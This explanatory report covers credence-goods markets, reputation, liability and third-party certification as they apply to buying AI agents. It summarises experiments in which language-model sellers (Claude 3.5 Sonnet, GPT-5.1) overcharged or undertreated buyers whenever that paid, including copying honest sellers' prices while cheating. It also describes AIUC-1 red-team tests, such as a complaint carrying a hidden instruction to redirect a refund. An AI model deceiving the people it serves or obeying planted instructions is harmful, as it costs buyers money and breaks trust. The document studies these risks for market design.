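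| | Buyers who took part | Large problems undertreated | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| No rule, with reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Observable treatment | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Observable treatment, with reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Duty to solve the problem | 99% | not possible | 92% |
| Duty, with reputation | 98% | not possible | 96% |

The duty had by far the largest effect. Reputation attracted more buyers when there was no rule, but the table shows no statistically significant effect of reputation on undertreatment or efficiency.

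Reputation could even hurt buyers. In markets with no rule and no competition, it raised buyers' participation from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible. But sellers undertreated just as often, and that was the fault that cost buyers most. Buyers earned 0.75 a round on average, when they could have had 1.6 by staying out.

One reason is that undertreatment is easy to miss. If a seller gives everyone the quick fix, only buyers with a large problem find out, so half the buyers see nothing wrong. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always discovered cheating and reputation worked much better. The two sets of experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the earlier argument that a reputation is worth protecting only if customers are likely to notice a lapse.

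Observable treatment also did less than expected, but for a different reason. Without competition, efficiency was 16% with the rule and 18% without any rule. The theory depends on sellers setting equal markups on both treatments, but only about 4% of their price pairs did so. The most common pair was 6 for a quick fix and 8 for an overhaul, which would give buyer and seller an average of 3 each if the seller were honest. But the markup is 4 on a quick fix and 2 on an overhaul, so even a seller who starts out meaning to be fair has a constant incentive to undertreat.

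Equal markups didn't guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. When the problem is small, a quick fix leaves the buyer with 6 and an unnecessary overhaul leaves 2. Sellers chose the overhaul 38% of the time, perhaps because they disliked earning less than the buyer and could equalize earnings at no cost to themselves. Equal markups remove the financial reason to cheat but don't reward honesty, so the seller's choice depends on other motives.

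### When language models sell

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the market with people and language models in both roles. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Each market lasted one round, so reputation played no part. About 300 people acted as sellers and another 305 as buyers, and a further 600 or so bought from Claude, which had instructions to maximize the seller's income. Efficiency here is total income as a share of the maximum of 24, so a market that everyone avoids still scores 27%:

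| Sellers | Buyers | No rule | Observable treatment | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude | People | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |
| Claude | Claude | 27% | 27% | 100% |

With no rule, people did better than the 50% that the theory predicts, because most sellers were honest. Only 15% to 20% overcharged, although nobody could have punished them, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of four customers. Claude cheated whenever the rules allowed it and it was profitable. Buyers seem to have suspected this, since with no rule about two-thirds of them bought from human sellers but at most half bought from Claude. When Claude was also the buyer, it never bought anything unless the seller had a duty to solve the problem. When sellers had that duty, people were as willing to buy from Claude as from a person.

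In one version, Erlei gave Claude data from the human market before it set its prices. With observable treatment, Claude charged 4 and 8, as many people had. Buyers took the equal markups as a good sign, and two-thirds of them bought. Claude gave all of them the quick fix, even though an overhaul would have been just as profitable. It had copied honest sellers' prices without treating buyers honestly, so an agent's prices can mislead people who interpret them as they would a person's.

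Human sellers also earned less because they were honest. With no rule, four human sellers earned 3.2 in total, while four Claude sellers earned from 5.2 to 10, depending on the data they had. Firms would therefore profit from handing such decisions to a model, even as the market as a whole got worse.

### When models deal with each other repeatedly

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put GPT-5.1 agents in every role. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and seller instructions, and 15 markets of 16 rounds. In the single-round markets, the duty again brought in every buyer. They left it out of the longer markets because it had already solved the problem, and tested private reputation there instead:

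| 16-round markets | Buyers who took part | Large problems undertreated | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sellers with no stated goal* | | | |
| No rule | 77% | almost 100% | 47% |
| No rule, with reputation | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| Observable treatment | 99% | 100% | 9% |
| Observable treatment, with reputation | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |
| *Sellers told to maximize their own payoff* | | | |
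| No rule | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| No rule, with reputation | 78% | 100% | 19% |
| Observable treatment | 89% | 97% | 20% |
| Observable treatment, with reputation | almost 100% | 100% | 35% |

Undertreatment was nearly universal. Reputation made a visible difference only when sellers had no stated goal and there was no rule. Sellers in that market still undertreated 87% of large problems, compared with 64% for the students in the equivalent market.

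The efficiency figures are harder to trust. If half of all problems are large and sellers undertreat 87% of them, efficiency can't exceed about 41%, yet Erlei and Meub report 78%. Their published prices and incomes imply that nearly three-quarters of the buyers served in those markets had small problems. For self-interested sellers with no rule, the same calculation puts the share of small problems at about 69% without reputation and 48% with it. These sellers undertreated every large problem with or without reputation, so the apparent drop in efficiency from 50% to 19% probably has more to do with the mix of problems than with reputation. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation and observable treatment have ambiguous effects on agent markets, but the undertreatment rates support the simpler conclusion that neither did much to stop the cheating.

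### Buyers who looked only at the price

The model buyers judged offers by how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. In one single-round market with observable treatment, sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 for a quick fix and 7 for an overhaul, with markups of 2 and 1. A buyer should therefore have expected a quick fix and an average gain of 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet every buyer bought. In another such market, self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, with equal markups of 3. By the standard theory, buyers could expect honest treatment and a gain of 3, but none bought.

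The buyers were lucky to stay away, because those sellers also intended to undertreat. But the buyers would have been just as wary of an honest seller at those prices, and they trusted dishonest sellers as soon as prices fell.

Over 16 rounds, sellers learned to cut prices until buyers came. With observable treatment, the accepted offers from self-interested sellers averaged a little under 3 for a quick fix and 4.8 for an overhaul, which costs 6 to provide. No seller could profit from an overhaul at that price, so buyers should have realized they would never get one. Prices of 3 and 7 would have made an overhaul more expensive for buyers but removed the seller's reason to withhold it. Competition made matters worse, since a seller who raised its overhaul price to a sensible level risked losing customers to a seller who kept it low.

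The buyers didn't learn much from experience either. With no rule and self-interested sellers, four buyers kept buying even though they could see the sellers' names and had a record of their own losses. Together they earned 55 over 16 rounds, when they could have earned 102 by staying out. This was partly bad luck with their problems, but even with an equal mix of problems they could expect only 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 from each purchase.

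### Sellers told to care about the buyer

A sentence in the seller's instructions did reduce cheating. Erlei and Meub told some sellers "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" (the buyer) and told others to maximize the two players' total payoff. Over 16 rounds, the fairness sellers undertreated fewer than 5% of large problems, and the total-payoff sellers undertreated at most 13%. Reported efficiency was between 75% and 95%, higher than the mix of problems alone would explain.

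The fairness sellers did overtreat 25% to 39% of small problems. A more serious problem is that kind instructions often lowered a seller's earnings. With no rule, total-payoff sellers lost about 1 a round, while sellers with no stated goal made about 2, so a firm choosing instructions for its own agent would not have picked the kind ones. Under the observable-treatment rule, however, fairness sellers earned 0.9 to 1.2 a round, more than sellers with no stated goal or a selfish one. The rule did little to restrain selfish sellers, but it may help considerate ones stay in business.

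The buyers in those markets couldn't see the instructions. In another part of the earlier study, Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, and told only some of the 610 human buyers that goal. With no rule, disclosure raised participation from 66% to 80% and efficiency from 52% to 74%. It also let sellers win customers by choosing considerate instructions. The share of buyers who chose a self-interested Claude fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who chose one told to maximize total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

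These buyers could rely on what they read because the experimenter guaranteed it. In an ordinary market, as Erlei points out, every seller would claim to have considerate instructions, so buyers would learn nothing from the claim. Disclosure would help the retailer only if somebody could check that the agent is running the stated instructions. Even then, the retailer would need evidence that the agent follows them.

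### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

Buyers may also make poor use of good information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to each make 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. People could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and "lemons" 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

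Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A group of 30, who faced nine lemons, also saw a data-quality score that gave every lemon away. The table gives the share of delegated decisions that went to lemons:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
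| Three | 32% | 6% | not tested |
| Six | 57% | 35% | not tested |
| Nine | 92% | 85% | 8% |

The accuracy score helped a great deal when most systems were good and very little when most were bad. With nine lemons, four systems had a high score and only one of them was good, so someone who always picked a high-scoring system would have got a lemon 75% of the time. An imperfect test is least useful when most products are bad, which is when a test is most needed, because most of the products that pass it are still bad.

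People who saw both scores could find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though the researchers had expected them to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Overconfidence or a wish to stay in control might explain this, but the study didn't test either. Good evidence about an agent may therefore be necessary for sensible adoption but not sufficient.

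This study has no real sellers, so it can't show whether disclosure would make sellers improve their products. Participants also learned immediately whether each decision was right, which makes these systems experience goods rather than credence goods. People choosing an agent for its safety would have less information to judge it by.

### What carries over to buying an agent

The duty looks better in these experiments than it could in practice, because the researchers enforced it perfectly by making undertreatment impossible. A real duty depends on contracts and courts, and Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that a court may be unable to tell whether a problem was solved, or whether the buyer's own conduct caused the failure. If the retailer's agent leaks an address, for example, the agent's builder can blame the retailer's settings. The experiments show how valuable it would be to make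 sellers answer for results, but not how close real liability can come to doing so.

These markets also don't test harm to third parties, because all the harm falls on the buyer. A firm could fulfil its duty to a retailer even if its agent broke into a courier's computers while processing every return correctly. Instructions to maximize the total payoff of buyer and seller don't account for the courier's losses either.

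The experiments differ from real markets in ways that could make reputation look either less or more effective than it is. Laboratory buyers know only their own history with a seller, and everyone knows when the market will end. News about a real builder can reach thousands of customers, and there is no fixed date after which it stops mattering, so reputation should restrain the builder more than it restrained the students. Public information may add less than one would expect, however. In the experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, reputation worked no better when buyers could see how a seller had treated everyone. Laboratory buyers also find out after every round whether their problem was solved, while the retailer gets no such regular feedback on its agent's security. This last difference probably matters most for faults that rarely show, and for those the experiments may overstate how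 well reputation works.

The lesson about markups carries over most directly. Detailed logs would show the retailer which tests its builder ran after an update, much as observable treatment does, but not whether those were the right tests. The retailer can, however, ask how the builder makes its money. A flat fee of 7 leaves the builder a profit of 5 on a quick fix and 1 on an overhaul, which gives it a reason to do less. Charging separately for the two, at the same markup, would remove that incentive, though the experiments suggest it wouldn't make a careless builder take more care.

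A retailer that lets an AI agent do its purchasing should be even more cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 are no longer leading models, and newer ones may understand sellers' incentives better, but they would need to be tested on offers like these to find out. The GPT-5.1 buyers also tended to choose the same low-priced seller. With no rule, no reputation and no stated goal for sellers, each seller with any customers served three of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.5 among the students. If purchasing agents behave this way in real markets, one careless supplier could win most of the customers.

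## What makes a third party's certificate informative

Most buyers in these experiments had to judge sellers on their own. In a real market, the retailer could look for a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a product or firm met a stated standard. Certificates are common in other industries, and researchers have sometimes been able to check their accuracy. A certificate helps the retailer choose an agent only if it is harder for careless builders to get than for careful ones, the certifier reports what it finds, and buyers understand the result and act on it.

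### Who gets the certificate

Suppose half the returns agents on the market are careful and half are careless. As in the earlier lemons example, buyers then offer 70, which doesn't cover a careful builder's cost of 80. Now a certifier starts testing agents, and passes 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. The share of careful agents among those it certifies is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

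Buyers will pay up to 85 for a certified agent, so a careful builder can stay in business if the certificate costs it less than 5 per sale. If the certifier passed 90% of careful builders and 90% of careless ones, buyers would still offer only 70. If careless builders were more likely than careful ones to hold the certificate, buyers should treat it as a warning.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that one well-known certificate was a warning. Websites paid the American certifiers TRUSTe and BBBOnLine up to about $8,000 a year for a privacy seal to display on their pages. To find out how the sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman served. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs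 that sites offered and scanned for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million of the most visited sites:

| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 2.5% |

*Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) reports that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Part of the gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

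TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one. One site with the seal belonged to a company whose advertising software reinstalled itself disguised as a printer driver. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 on and decided that none required a member to change anything.

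TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But buyers need to know how certified sites compare with uncertified ones, and they can't work that out from a 12% failure rate. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, and a site could follow them and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. But Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. The retailer could make the same mistake with the data-security badges on Alder's and Birch's sales pages.

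BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. About seven would be expected by chance, but the difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also held among sites with downloads or forms, but the published estimate for those sites is in the opposite direction. Close examination was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

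Edelman suggests that a misleading seal can survive if people are slow to learn to ignore it, because sites would stop paying for it only once people did. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies, and less respectable ones could later benefit from the good impression those had made. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that sites' behavior hadn't changed over time, because Edelman had no data on how they behaved in earlier years.

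A certificate can also go out of date. The US Federal Trade Commission (2015) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases. Because an AI agent's behavior can drift, even an annual review done on time may be too infrequent.

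### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An honest certifier may tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Even so, it can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose the agents on the market vary evenly in value to buyers from 0 to 100, and each builder knows what its own agent is worth. The builders have already paid their development costs. Without a certifier, every agent sells for the average of 50. Now a certifier sells a certificate for 49 to any builder, without testing its agent. If buyers assume that an agent without the certificate is worthless, every builder pays. Buyers learn nothing and still offer 50, of which the certifier takes 49. A builder with an excellent agent can't avoid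 this by refusing to pay, because buyers would assume its agent was worthless.

The certifier would earn much less by publishing exact grades for a single fee. The best fee would be 25, and only builders whose agents were worth more than 50 would pay it. A builder whose agent was worth exactly 50 would keep 25 after the fee, the same as it would get by selling the agent without a grade, because ungraded agents would be worth 25 on average and sell for that price. The certifier would collect 25 from half the builders, or an average of 12.5 per agent on the market, instead of 49.

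Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, found that a certifier that can charge more for better grades earns the maximum profit even if it reveals everything. With a flat fee, it can earn the same profit only by making its certificates vaguer. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

A certifier earns less from a certificate that reveals nothing when builders can choose how much care to take. If buyers can't tell carefully built agents from careless ones, builders have no reason to be careful, and there is less value for the certifier to take a share of. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that the certifier must then reveal some information to give sellers an incentive to invest in quality. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, a monopoly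 certifier gives buyers an imprecise signal of quality.

The sellers in Lizzeri's model also know exactly how good their products are, but agent builders often don't, so a test could produce information that nobody had before. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) found that a monopoly certifier reveals everything sellers already know but restricts this new information, even if testing is free.

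A certifier can reveal how confident builders are in their agents by offering certificates at several prices and letting buyers see which one each builder chose. Buyers will pay more for an agent with an expensive certificate, and if the certifier sets its prices correctly, builders gain nothing by pretending to be more confident than they are. But if the cheap certificate came with a thorough test, confident builders would want it, because they expect to pass. The certifier would then have to lower the price of the expensive certificate to keep them buying it, so it may prefer to leave out the test.

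Many certifiers publish only the fact that a product passed. *Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products on a pass/fail basis, typically keeps the exact test results confidential. If Alder and Birch have both passed, the retailer should ask both builders for the test results.

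### Who pays the examiner

Certifiers may also report something false, especially in the seller-pays model, where the firm being examined chooses and pays the examiner. Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, commonly work this way. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, their fees often rose with the rating, which gave them a reason to rate too generously.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies of bias in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles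 of debt, within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams' ratings predicted later downgrades.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge fees upfront, so that they would earn the same whatever rating they gave. Pollrich and Strausz's result implies that flat fees could make ratings vaguer. But their model assumes that certifiers never lie, and the reform was meant to stop inflated ratings, so it might be worthwhile even if it made ratings vaguer.

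If buyers paid for certificates, certifiers would not need to please sellers, but buyers would learn nothing about a product from a missing certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay, buyers can learn something from a missing certificate, because a seller with a good product would probably have bought one. When buyers pay, the certifier also has an incentive to keep the market opaque. It may therefore be better for sellers to keep paying but lose the power to choose their examiner.

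### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit annual environmental audits since 1996. An audit is an examination by an outside party with access to information the public does not have. Each factory that Duflo and colleagues studied hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed a false report.

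Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping measurements. They had reputations to protect, but their customers were the factories, which preferred lenient auditors.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes together:

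- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

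Late in the second year, the colleges visited a sample of factories under the old system to check their auditors' reports. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A reading in that band indicates compliance and is less suspicious than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

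The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and it came from the worst polluters. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

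The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty, so honest audits may change little if nobody acts on the results.

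Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee without taking the readings if there were no repeat measurements, and lenient auditors would still attract more customers without random assignment. They tentatively estimate that the changes cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, and warn that the results might weaken over time if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

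It is hard to say how typical Gujarat is. Duflo and colleagues describe earlier research on auditors' incentives as mainly theoretical, citing a 2010 survey by Dranove and Jin among other work. In every other market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. The conflict of interest is therefore widespread, but auditors elsewhere may resist it better, especially in markets with a few large audit firms that have more to lose. If Alder's builder presents an audit, the retailer should ask who chose the auditor, whether the fee depended on the result, and whether anybody repeated a sample of the tests.

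### Whether buyers understand and act

Even a truthful certificate has little effect on sellers if buyers ignore it. The hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 are a well-known test of whether buyers use such information. The cards were easy to use because customers could read a single letter in the window before going in. They reduced franchised restaurants' free-riding on their chains' names.

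In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that customers responded to restaurants' hygiene grades and that hygiene scores rose. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell by 20%, only partly because customers switched to cleaner restaurants. The rest of the drop seemed to come from restaurants becoming cleaner.

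The finding about illness has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) added more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the fall in illness disappeared once they had improved the original data and methods. They also point to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which hit the south of the state. If the outbreak was already fading when the cards were introduced, illness would have fallen without them.

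Their study doesn't challenge the cards' effect on customers, but it weakens the case that the cards made food safer. Inspection scores can't show whether food became safer, because an inspector who knows that a restaurant will lose customers if it gets a B may be reluctant to give one. Similarly, if buyers started choosing AI agents by a single safety score, builders would have a strong reason to raise the score, whether or not their agents became safer. Checking whether the agents were safer would require tracking the actual harm they caused.

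### A market that settles for unreliable AI

Few buyers can read an AI test report as easily as a letter in a restaurant window. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model what happens when only some of them understand it. Two firms each choose whether to sell a reliable or an unreliable AI product. Reliability is worth *v* to a customer but brings an inconvenience *ℓ*, for example because the product is slower. Everyone notices the inconvenience, but only a share *λ* of customers understand the certificate and know that the product is more reliable. On average, customers therefore think the reliable product is better by

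λv − ℓ

If *v* is 10 and *ℓ* is 4, the reliable product's true advantage is 6. But if only 30% of customers understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, so the average customer would choose the worse product at the same price. If 70% understand it, the perceived advantage is 7 − 4 = 3. The reliable product looks better only when more than 40% of customers understand the certificate.

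Whether a firm will build it also depends on costs. Suppose reliability adds 1 to the cost of serving each customer, and developing it costs 0.5 per potential customer. Customers also have other reasons to prefer one firm, such as how well its product works with their existing software, and these are worth up to 4 to them. In the model, each firm then earns 2 per potential customer if both products are unreliable. If *Δ* is the perceived advantage, a firm that alone becomes reliable earns

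(11 + Δ)²/72 − 0.5

This is about 0.9 when 30% of customers understand the certificate, so neither firm makes the change. When 70% understand it, the figure is about 2.2, so the change is worthwhile. The other firm then does better by following than by staying unreliable, so both products become reliable.

When only 30% of customers understand the certificate, the market is in what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. One reliable firm would make customers and firms together better off by about 1.6 per potential customer, after development costs. But customers who don't understand the certificate won't pay for reliability, although they would benefit from it as much as anyone, so no firm builds a reliable product. In Akerlof's lemons market, by contrast, good products already exist but their owners withhold them.

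The trap depends on customers drawing no conclusions from a missing certificate. In the empty-certificate example, buyers assumed the worst about any product without a certificate, so every builder had to pay for one. In this model, a firm without a certificate loses only the customers who understand what its rival's certificate means. Real buyers are probably somewhere in between. A company's security team might reject an agent for lacking a certificate, while a small shop might not know the certificate exists.

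Better certification, with standard tests and clear reports, is one of three remedies that Zhang and colleagues compare. It raises the share of customers who understand the certificate, and it leaves unreliable products on sale for people who want something fast and cheap. It may not be enough if reliability is expensive to develop. In their example, neither firm would start building a reliable product if development cost more than about 0.7 per potential customer, even if 70% of customers understood the certificate.

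A minimum standard bans the unreliable product, so customers don't need to understand anything. In the example, it would bring a gain of

10 − 4 − 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 4

per customer, because both firms would have to pay for development. But the same standard would do harm where mistakes matter less. If reliability were worth only 5, for example when an agent tags product photographs, the result would be a loss of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend setting standards for particular uses.

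Liability makes an unreliable product more expensive to sell, because its maker has to pay for some of the harm it causes. Suppose this adds 4 to the expected cost of serving each customer. If only 30% of customers understand the certificate, a firm then gains as much from becoming reliable as it would if 70% understood it and there were no liability. Liability gives firms a reason to become reliable even when buyers are uninformed, but somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the product.

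These results are theoretical, and the choice of numbers affects where the trap begins. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders and assumes that certificates are always truthful. That assumption matters most for another of Zhang and colleagues' proposals, to reduce the liability of firms that pass an audit or earn a certificate. This would give firms another reason to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to them. If firms could still choose their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, some might reduce their liability without becoming any safer.

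## Audits and certificates for AI agents

The matching badges on Alder's and Birch's sales pages could come from very different examinations. An accountant may have checked how the builder protects data, a certification body may have checked how the builder manages AI, or someone may have attacked the agent to see what it would do. Only the attack would directly test whether the agent gives a customer's address to a persuasive stranger.

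### Three examinations a builder can buy

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls under rules set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Controls are routine safeguards, such as reviewing code before release or closing the accounts of employees who leave. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, which makes it more useful. The retailer can ask to read either report instead of relying on the badge.

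Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. This could change, as the accounting firm KPMG expects forthcoming revisions to the SOC 2 criteria to cover newer technologies, including AI.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and who is responsible for what. An accredited certification body checks that the organization has such a management system and follows it. Birch's builder could review risks in an orderly way, pass the audit, and still sell an agent that skips identity checks.

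AIUC-1 covers the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

| | What the examiner looks at | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The builder's controls over its service | How the agent behaves |
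| ISO 42001 | The builder's system for managing AI | Whether that system produced a safe agent |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | How the agent behaves with other tools or settings, or after an update |

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes an audit process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first firm authorized to carry out these audits, so it has an interest in promoting them.

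The first step, scoping, determines which agent the certificate will cover. A builder with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. AIUC then gathers evidence, including policies, technical documents and the builder's own testing procedures, and looks for gaps. AIUC helps the builder fix them, for example by rewriting a policy or adding a technical safeguard.

Next, AIUC attacks the agent, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey planted instructions. If the agent handles returns, for example, a tester might write a complaint containing a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different card. Finally, the auditor reviews all the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

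The amount of testing seems to vary. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and has a certificate itself, describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for an agent that interviews its staff to record their expertise. CFO Dive reports that the agent went through more than 900 tests, which KPMG said revealed no critical or major weaknesses.

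AIUC does a full audit annually but repeats its technical tests at least every quarter, which is better than leaving a certificate unchecked for a year. But if the agent's model changes at a random time between tests, the agent will run on the new model for about six weeks on average before the next scheduled test. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the retailer should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

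In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer would learn about both the builder's controls and the agent's behavior, which neither examination fully covers alone. The claim of independence is harder to accept without knowing how the examiners make their money.

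### What Zeltser objects to

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence but has three concerns about it.

The first is scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the builder decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. Birch's builder could have a version certified that only answers questions about orders, then sell the retailer one that also issues refunds. The certificate would be genuine but nearly useless to the retailer. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined. Buyers should also look closely at the tests for safety and harm to society, because a builder can satisfy some of those controls with documents alone.

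The second concern is that the builder chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" examinations have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Factories in Gujarat also chose their auditors, with bad results. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so an auditor couldn't invent a good score, but it could still judge the written evidence leniently.

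The third concern, which Zeltser considers the most serious, is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001, by contrast, need accreditation from another organization. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combined roles create a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to the seller-pays model of credit rating agencies.

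Schellman's account of the process adds to this concern, because AIUC helps the builder close its gaps and then tests the result. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), warns in *Schellman CEO* that in audits of AI developers, an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. Schellman itself does not advise the companies it audits, which helps, but it relies partly on tests that AIUC ran.

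AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by certifying bad agents, because their insurance business would have to pay for the failures. The rating agencies had no such stake. Suppose AIUC would earn $100,000 a year from certifying and insuring a careless agent. It would do better to turn the agent away if it expected $150,000 in claims, but it would profit from being lenient if it expected only $30,000.

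The reply is therefore strongest for failures that customers notice and can claim for, and weaker for hidden failures or harm to outsiders who never learn which agent was responsible. If a builder buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay. AIUC does have an incentive to be strict, but that incentive misses some of the same failures as a builder's fear of losing customers.

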